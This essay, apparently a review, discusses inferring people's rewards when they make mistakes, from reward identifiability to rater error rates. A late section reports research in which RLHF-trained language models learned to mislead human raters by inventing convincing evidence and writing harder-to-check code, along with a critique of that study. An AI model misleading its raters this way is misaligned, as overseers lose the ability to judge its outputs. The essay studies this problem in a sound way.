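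An observer who could build any environment would need only a few to work out a person's rewards. Amin and Singh first let the person choose one state from each of several pairs, which halves the number of candidates for the best state each time, and find the worst state in the same way. For every other state, they then offer a choice between staying there and gambling between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent. With 100 states, about 21 environments would be enough to find every reward to within 1 per cent of the range. This assumes that the person is optimal and that the observer sees the whole policy each time. Amin and Singh consider this much control over the environment unrealistic, so they also study an observer who can only put up walls.

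People are noisy, and noise makes the problem easier in one way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a person who maximises reward but also gains something from keeping their choices random, which leads to a version of the Boltzmann formula. In one environment, the rewards that fit this person's policy π are

f(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)],

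where E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The observer can choose the value v(s) of each state freely, so a world with 100 states leaves 100 numbers undetermined. The difficulty is that each choice combines what the person gets now with what they expect later.

Suppose a student with β = 1 counts tomorrow's rewards half as much as today's. An evening class is worth a at the time and v the next day, so the log-odds of going are a + 0.5 · v. The student goes 62 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of 0.5. That rate fits both a dull but useful class (a = −2, v = 5) and an enjoyable class that leaves the student exhausted (a = 3, v = −5).

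Suppose another class feels the same at the time but has its next-day effect half as often. The log-odds of the student going are a + 0.25 · v, so the student goes 32 per cent of the time if the class is dull and useful, and 85 per cent if it is enjoyable and exhausting.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount rates in the same environment, are generally enough. The person must pursue the same reward in both, and the two situations must differ enough that the equation

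w(s) − γ · E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ · Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only if w or w̃ is constant. The tildes mark the second situation. This condition prevents a change in the state values of one environment from cancelling out a change in the other. Either only one reward then fits both policies, apart from an added constant, or none does.

Finding that no reward fits two environments would be useful, because it would show the observer that something is wrong with the planner, the transition rules or the assumption that the person wanted the same thing in both. The observer can't get this warning from a single environment, because for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, there is a reward that fits.

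The environments also have to differ enough to limit the effect of estimation errors. In the evening-class example, we find v by dividing the difference between the two log-odds by 0.25, so an error of 0.1 in one of them changes v by 0.4. If the second class had its next-day effect 96 per cent as often as the first, we would divide by 0.02, and the same error would change v by 5. Cao and colleagues warn that estimation errors can make a reward hard to recover in practice even when it is identifiable in theory.

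### Rewards beyond the horizon

A change of environment helps only if it lets the reward influence what the person does. Suppose someone stands on the third square of a seven-square corridor. A sweet worth 1 to them is on the first square, a prize of unknown worth is on the seventh, and they can have only one. Their planner looks only two moves ahead.

The person goes left and takes the sweet. They would do the same whether the prize were worth nothing or 1,000. An observer who knows the planner will therefore learn nothing about the prize's value, however often the person walks down this corridor. An observer who assumes perfect foresight and no discounting will wrongly conclude that the prize is worth less than the sweet.

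The observer could shorten the corridor to five squares and start the person in the middle. Both items would be two moves away, and the choice would show which one the person prefers. But the observer can't shorten everything this way, and watching a student who plans two days ahead reveals little about what the student would want from a career.

### Discounting as an error

Many people discount hyperbolically, which is one explanation for why Alice put off her tedious paper. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits have a reward of 30. The person divides a reward by 2 if it is one step away and by 3 if it is two steps away. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 =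 1. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home.

This person's behavior depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute person follows the original plan and exercises. A naive person joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated person foresees going home and never joins. Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each planner, much like the Boltzmann formula, and ask what an observer could learn from unlimited data.

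Their results concern tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. In almost any such task, for every reward there is another that leads to exactly the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under ordinary discounting at rate γ. The task only needs some action that affects the chance of reaching some state. The exception is a person whose weight on the next step, relative to the present, equals γ. Even then, the same problem arises in some tasks unless the person's discounting matches ordinary discounting over every delay that could matter.

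In the evening class example, an assistant might treat the student's impatience as a mistake and weight tomorrow's rewards by 0.9 instead of 0.5. The dull but useful class is then worth −2 + 4.5 = 2.5, and the enjoyable but exhausting one is worth 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. The assistant should encourage the student to attend the first and avoid the second, even though the student's attendance is the same for both.

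This is a serious problem for calibration, which aims to identify errors such as impatience so that an assistant can avoid them. The theorem also covers a person who discounts in the ordinary way but at a different rate from the assistant, so the problem isn't specific to hyperbolic discounting. However, the theorem allows any reward function and considers one environment at a time. A second class with a weaker next-day effect would still separate the two explanations.

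### Mistakes that reveal more

Some errors make a person's goals easier to infer. Suppose the prize at the end of the seven-square corridor is worth 10, and the observer wants to know whether the person likes the sweet. Someone with perfect foresight goes right whether they like it or not, but someone who looks two moves ahead goes left if they like it.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, looked for this effect by simulating eight biases, including noise, optimism and several forms of short-sightedness. The observer knew the planner exactly and had to choose among 64 possible rewards in small random environments. After 30 steps, seven of the eight biases, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. The comparison used the best strength for each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse, so the experiment shows that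 biases can help but not that they usually do.

In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged into a gap. Watching them removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about the reward. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead drove much the same under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing from them.

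These findings are compatible with the theorem about discounting. Chan and colleagues start with a short list of rewards and measure how much the observer learns on average, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward and ask whether the observer can be sure of the best policy.

Chan and colleagues also tested an observer who treated every simulated person as Boltzmann-rational. This observer could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the initial guess. Observers who assumed the right bias at the wrong strength, or the wrong form of short-sightedness, often did much better. A rough model of the right kind of error may therefore be good enough, at least for simulated people.

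### Which planner errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact condition for when an observer can safely use the wrong planner. Suppose the observer assumes the planner f, but the person's planner is g. With unlimited data, the observer is certain to reach an acceptable reward only if, for every reward, g produces the behaviour that f would produce for some equivalent reward. f must also lead to an acceptable reward when it is the correct planner.

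We can count two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The paper proves that such rewards differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

In the study-room example, a wrong β could not reverse the student's inferred preference, because it has the same effect as multiplying every reward by a positive number, which keeps the ranking. A wrong pull could reverse it, since the effect is the same as raising or lowering the reward of whichever slot is the default.

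Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a very mild error in the assumed planner can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a similar conclusion about the worst case but also give conditions that rule it out. They measure the error in a planner by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more.

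Hong and colleagues' negative result applies when actions vary continuously, like the position of a slider. Suppose people who want a high outcome tend to choose high positions. One person wants a low outcome but is strangely drawn to a tiny range of positions near the top. Because the range is so narrow, the person rarely chooses it, and the observer's assumed planner is almost exactly right. But if the only data are choices from that range, the observer will infer that the person wants a high outcome. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any set of data and any assumed planner, there could be a person like this whose true planner is arbitrarily close to the assumed one, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They think such a case is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to match the data exactly.

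Their positive result is

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · KL divergence,

where the divergence compares the true planner with the assumed one at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. It requires the data to fit a single reward best under the true planner. It also requires both planners to be strongly log-concave, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards, by at least c, as the numbers describing the reward change. This fails if an action becomes less likely as a reward grows and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues show that this can happen even in a three-by-three grid, where going up is best when a certain reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

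We can apply the bound to the study room. The student keeps the default slot 73 per cent of the time. At the student's true preference of 50p, an observer who ignores the pull would predict 62 per cent, so the KL divergence is about 0.026. If we know that the student's preference is no more than £1 either way, c is about 0.15. The squared error is then at most 0.35, so the error is at most 59p. The observer's actual error is 50p.

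The bound doesn't include the error from having few observations, because Hong and colleagues define the true reward as the one inferred from the same data using the true planner. It is also loose for some biases. They show that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to a person's error about how actions work, but with the discount of 0.98 and five actions in their grid simulations, the multiplier is 25,000 times the largest reward. The inferred reward got worse much more gradually in those simulations than this bound allows.

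They also tested data from ten people playing the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. They trained a program to imitate the players, then inferred the landing pad's position from the program's behaviour. The inferred position became more accurate as they moved the observer's model in steps from a near-optimal player towards the imitation. This is encouraging, but they inferred only a single number, the pad's position, and every step brought the model closer to the program that had produced the behaviour. A planner fitted on other tasks might be wrong in a different way.

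A small error in the reward also doesn't guarantee low regret. Hong and colleagues point out that in some new environments, a slight mismatch between the inferred and true rewards causes a large difference in performance.

### How accurate calibration has to be

The required accuracy depends on how the assistant will use the answer. If the supervisor knows β and the target choice rate, any error in the student's pull b becomes an error of the same size, in pounds, in the inferred preference. To learn which slot the student prefers, the supervisor must estimate b to within 0.5. About 65 calibration bookings with equal payments would achieve this 95 per cent of the time. Measuring the preference to within 10p would take about 1,600 bookings.

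Accuracy matters more when the target behaviour strongly favours one option. The constant c measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward, and for two options with β = 1 it is at most p · (1 − p), where p is the probability of keeping the default. If the student keeps the default more than 99 per cent of the time, with log-odds of 5, the same KL divergence allows a squared error about 30 times as large as it does at 73 per cent. For the prize beyond the person's horizon in the corridor, c is zero, so the bound does not limit the error.

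The supervisor can sometimes make the target task more informative. Offering the student £4 to use the other slot would reduce the log-odds from 5 to 1, so the student would switch often enough for the supervisor to estimate how strong the preference is. The supervisor would then remove the effect of the £4 from the estimate. This works only if the payment doesn't also change how the student chooses.

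## When no calibration task resembles the decision that matters

A supervisor can pay a student £4 to use a different room, but nobody can pay the student to want a different life. Ghosal and colleagues admit that their experiments assume an observer can "incept" a calibration reward into someone's head, and they say that how to estimate β in practice is an open question. They note that such calibration has worked in some settings, such as the driving simulator used for MIND MELD, but expect it to be difficult in others.

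Calibration is difficult for the decisions people would most like help with. An experimenter can tell someone to collect coins or steer towards a ball because these tasks are small and it is clear what counts as success. Decisions about careers, politics and long-run values are large, and it is unclear what counts as success in them.

Suppose a careers adviser wants to learn what mistakes a student makes in choosing jobs. The adviser could ask the student to choose between pairs of jobs as though only salary mattered, then check the choices against the real salaries. This would show how well the student judges salaries. But many people make poor career choices because they misjudge what they will enjoy, and the exercise can't reveal that mistake because it tells the student to value only salary. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point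 out that people may not have full access to their own reward. A calibration task in which the experimenter supplies the reward can't detect the errors that result.

Calibration also faces practical obstacles. The student will choose only a few careers, and may need decades to find out how each choice went. In politics, people disagree about what a good outcome is, so an experimenter who scored votes by their effect on the voter's income would record many sincere choices as mistakes.

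### Why more data does not supply a model of mistakes

Paul Christiano argued in 2015 that modelling people's mistakes would remain hard even with unlimited data. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress even on this problem.

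Christiano argues that a machine can rely on accurate predictions of an expert's behaviour if it only has to match the expert. To do better, it must keep some of that behaviour and discard the rest, and it uses its model of the expert's mistakes to choose which parts to discard. He therefore calls this model "the main affair". Researchers usually choose the model that predicts best, but they could predict the expert's behaviour perfectly and still not know which parts were mistakes.

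He also didn't expect anyone to write the model down by hand. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and he doubted that describing how people fall short of rationality would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. He thought progress in cognitive science might supply an answer, but was more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

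Calibration tasks address part of this argument, because accurate prediction is a useful test again when the observer knows the reward. But Christiano already accepted that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. He doubted that they would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, and in those cases nobody can set the reward by telling a person what to pursue.

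### Test questions for raters

People who rate language models' answers can check a sum, but it is much harder for them to check whether a summary of a long legal dispute is fair or whether a business plan is sound.

Developers can mix in test questions whose answers they already know. Each one is a calibration task in which the developer assumes that the rater wants to pick the better answer. If a rater gets 90 out of 100 right, the estimated error rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 17 per cent. The developer can then treat the rater's verdict on an ordinary question as odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the chosen answer.

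In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate raters' error rates without knowing the right answers. They applied their method to anaesthetists who had judged the same patients' fitness for an operation. Like the more recent method for raters of language models, it estimates the right answers and the raters' reliability together, starting from a guess such as the majority verdict.

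A simple case shows why disagreements contain this information. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and rater i is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is correct. Let eᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for someone who guesses. If Aᵢⱼ is the share of questions on which raters i and j agree, then

2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = eᵢ · eⱼ.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of questions, raters 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and raters 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

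e₁² = 0.48 · 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

This gives e₁ = 0.8, so rater 1 is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for rater 2 and 70 per cent for rater 3.

But e₁ could also be −0.8, which would mean the three raters are right only 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. This is the reversed explanation again, which the developer has to rule out by assuming that raters mostly do better than chance.

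The equation also requires independent errors. Once we know the right answer to a question, learning that one rater got it wrong must not change the chance that another did. Suppose instead that 15 per cent of questions have a wrong answer so tempting that every rater picks it, and that on the rest each rater errs independently 10 per cent of the time. Any two raters will agree on about 85 per cent of questions, and the equation will give each rater an accuracy of 92 per cent, when the real figure is 76.5 per cent. Test questions would reveal the shared mistake, but only if some of them had such tempting wrong answers.

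### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Suppose a rater gets 90 per cent of the test questions right by checking the facts. On questions that the rater can't check, the rater goes by how polished the answers look, and picks the more polished one 90 per cent of the time. If the better answer is the more polished one in only 40 per cent of these pairs, the rater will pick the better answer with probability

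0.4 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.42.

A developer who applied the error rate from the test questions would put the odds that each chosen answer is better at 9 to 1, but the true odds are about 1.4 to 1 that it is worse.

Asking more raters can increase the developer's confidence without making the verdict more accurate. If three raters like this one all prefer the same answer, a developer who treats their errors as independent will multiply the odds and get 729 to 1 in favour of that answer. Because all three are responding to polish, the true odds are still about 1.5 to 1 against it.

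The developer can reduce this problem by paying experts to work slowly through some of the hard questions, then using the ones they settle as calibration tasks. This doesn't help with questions that nobody can settle.

### How training can change the error rate

A developer who trains a system on approval also changes what the raters see. Suppose a rater approves 10 per cent of wrong answers. Nine in ten of the wrong answers are clumsy, and the rater approves 2 per cent of those. The rest are persuasive, and the rater approves 82 per cent of those. Together this makes

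0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.82 = 0.10.

Now suppose the developer trains the system on questions it can't answer correctly. The system can earn more approval only by making its wrong answers persuasive. If it learns to make every wrong answer persuasive, the rater will approve 82 per cent of them.

The rater hasn't changed, but training changed the mix of answers, and the original 10 per cent described the rater's errors on the old mix. Test questions made from the system's old answers would still show 10 per cent. A planner that included the rater's weakness for persuasive errors would have predicted the result, which a single error rate could not.

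The developer could make new test questions from the system's latest answers. But if the system has learned to answer the checkable questions correctly, the developer will have few wrong answers to test the raters on.

### An early demonstration

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people misjudged a model's work before and after the model was trained with RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

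The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students with programming experience for the second, and checked their skills on warm-up examples. They also rewarded accuracy, paying $3 for a correct verdict about a story and $1.50 for a wrong one.

During training, one version of the story model received reward from a model of human verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from a model of chatbot users' general preferences. The programming model received reward for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests.

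| Task | Raters' overall error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, raters did worse than chance, which no positive β can represent.

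The raters used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazy. The trained story models made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the tests that raters tried. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead, they became more accurate and misled people much less often.

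### Does ordinary training have this effect?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these experiments and found that the story models had little chance to learn the truth. The software cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model that gave the reward didn't see the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The software also cut many of the programming problems short.

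Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, using a newer model and showing the full story to both models. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the story again, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They concluded that the original setup had probably inflated the effect considerably. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, since real raters often can't check everything either.

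The criticism is strong evidence against expecting such large effects from ordinary training, but weaker evidence against the point that matters for calibration. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people, and nothing they found casts doubt on the finding that the error rate in the same group of raters rose by 7 to 16 percentage points when the outputs changed. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

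Later work has looked more at the models that developers train to stand in for raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models on pairs of answers that differed in one superficial feature. The models preferred the answer with more visible structure, such as lists, 89.5 per cent of the time, and the wordier answer 60.1 per cent of the time. When the feature was vagueness or jargon, they disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. Across all the features, the correlation between a feature's presence and preference was 0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. A developer could therefore calibrate the raters perfectly and still train a system on errors that the raters didn't make.

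People share some of these tastes. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper on stylistic habits in research writing, reports that both raters and the models trained on their choices favour lists, bold text and answers that agree with the user. It cites earlier research that attributes much of the measured gain from preference training to longer answers.

These findings show that training still rewards features that have little to do with quality, but not how often a 2026 system fools a careful person. The error rates from Wen and colleagues are a poor guide because their models had about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

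### Modelling what the rater believes

A rater who approves a bad result may not have seen what happened. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from a video, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. An observer who assumed the raters had seen correctly would conclude that they wanted the hand in front of the ball, but one who knew they believed the hand had grasped the ball would correctly credit their approval to grasping.

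To make this precise, Lang and Forré describe each episode by a list of features. Let λ(ω) be how far feature ω is really present, ε(ω) how far the rater believes it is present, and R(ω) how much the rater values it. The episode's true worth and the rating are then

true worth = Σ λ(ω) · R(ω),

rating = Σ ε(ω) · R(ω).

An observer who knows ε can solve for R from the ratings, then use R to work out what the episode was really worth.

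Some ambiguity may remain. Suppose a rater gives 10 points whenever they believe the robot has grasped the ball and lifted it, and 0 when they believe it has done neither. Grasping might be worth 10 points and lifting 0, or grasping 3 and lifting 7. The difference matters only if the robot can grasp the ball without lifting it, in which case the observer needs an episode where the rater believes this happened. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs, taken together, cover every combination of features that is possible in the environment.

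This approach relies on known beliefs instead of a known reward. That can be an advantage, because an observer can often infer a rater's beliefs from what the video showed, or ask the rater. But the observer also has to know which features the rater thinks in terms of, and the equations treat every error as a false belief about what happened. They would not fit a rater who knew an answer was wrong but approved it because it was flattering.

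In 2024, Lang and his co-authors modelled a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré consider that unrealistic for people, so they turned to features. They prove that the observer doesn't need the rater's exact features, as long as the observer's model can represent everything the true one could and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

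### Doing without known rewards

An observer who can't set any reward could try to estimate the planner and the reward together. Ghosal and colleagues mention fitting β to ordinary feedback by averaging over the rewards the person might have. For each value of β, the observer would calculate how probable the feedback is under each candidate reward, weight the results by how plausible each reward seemed beforehand, and add them up. The observer would then choose the β with the highest total.

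The answer then depends on those initial judgements. An observer who expects the options to differ twice as much in value will infer a β half as large from the same choices. Shah and colleagues used a different assumption for the same purpose, a near-optimal starting point.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume more about the planner. In their model, people plan a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. The observer can therefore recognise a goal even when the person fails to reach it. For example, a student who starts an essay, finds that the library lacks a vital book and switches topic may still want a good mark. But if the student's failures have some other cause, such as overconfidence about writing speed, the observer may infer the wrong goal.

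Another approach is to ask people what they approve of after thinking it over. The student may put off the paper every day but, when asked, wish they had started earlier. If the student wants the same thing in both cases, the difference must come from error, and the observer has learned something about the planner without setting a reward. But the observer still has to decide whether to trust the behavior or the answer. The considered answer is misleading when, for example, someone praises serious novels because that sounds respectable but reads detective stories because they are more fun.

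An observer could also examine how a person reaches a decision. Suppose a brain scan finds a signal that grows as the deadline approaches and always precedes work. The signal could reflect a wish to finish, a fear of embarrassment, or a sense of time that has nothing to do with wanting. The observer might find the signal that tracks coins in a maze and look for it when the student thinks about careers, but that assumes the signal means the same thing in both places.

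### Interpreting the answers

Armstrong makes a general version of this objection in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020). People's statements and approval are also behaviour, and a machine needs what he calls bridging assumptions to treat them as evidence about preferences. Someone who orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it and recommends the restaurant to friends probably likes it, but the same behaviour is little evidence of that if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant.

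His most troubling example concerns heroin. A person would normally say no if asked beforehand whether they want it, but yes if asked after being given it. In a method called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the machine assumes that people know their own reward and are trying to communicate it, so it has to find a reward that makes both answers correct. One candidate makes heroin bad for people who were asked first and good for people who were given it without being asked, which would give a machine that accepted this reward a reason not to ask.

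A rule against changing people's tastes would forbid too much. Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let a machine gently argue for the strawberries but would not let it push heroin, even though the person would end up endorsing the result in both cases. To treat the two differently, the machine needs an assumption about which ways of changing someone's mind are acceptable.

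Rohin Shah, whose comments had prompted the post, agreed that inferring rewards by assuming people are rational would be very strange and probably unsafe. His point had been a narrower one about whether a machine would manipulate its own learning process, and Armstrong acknowledged misreading Shah.

Answers are still useful despite Armstrong's objection, as are known rewards. But the objection means someone has to choose the assumptions, and for careers and politics there may be no known answers to check them against. A commenter on Christiano's argument suggested that when a preference is unclear, a machine should protect the person's ability to choose, even if that means satisfying their preferences less well. For example, an assistant that can't tell whether the student would be happier in law or teaching could still remind the student of both application deadlines.
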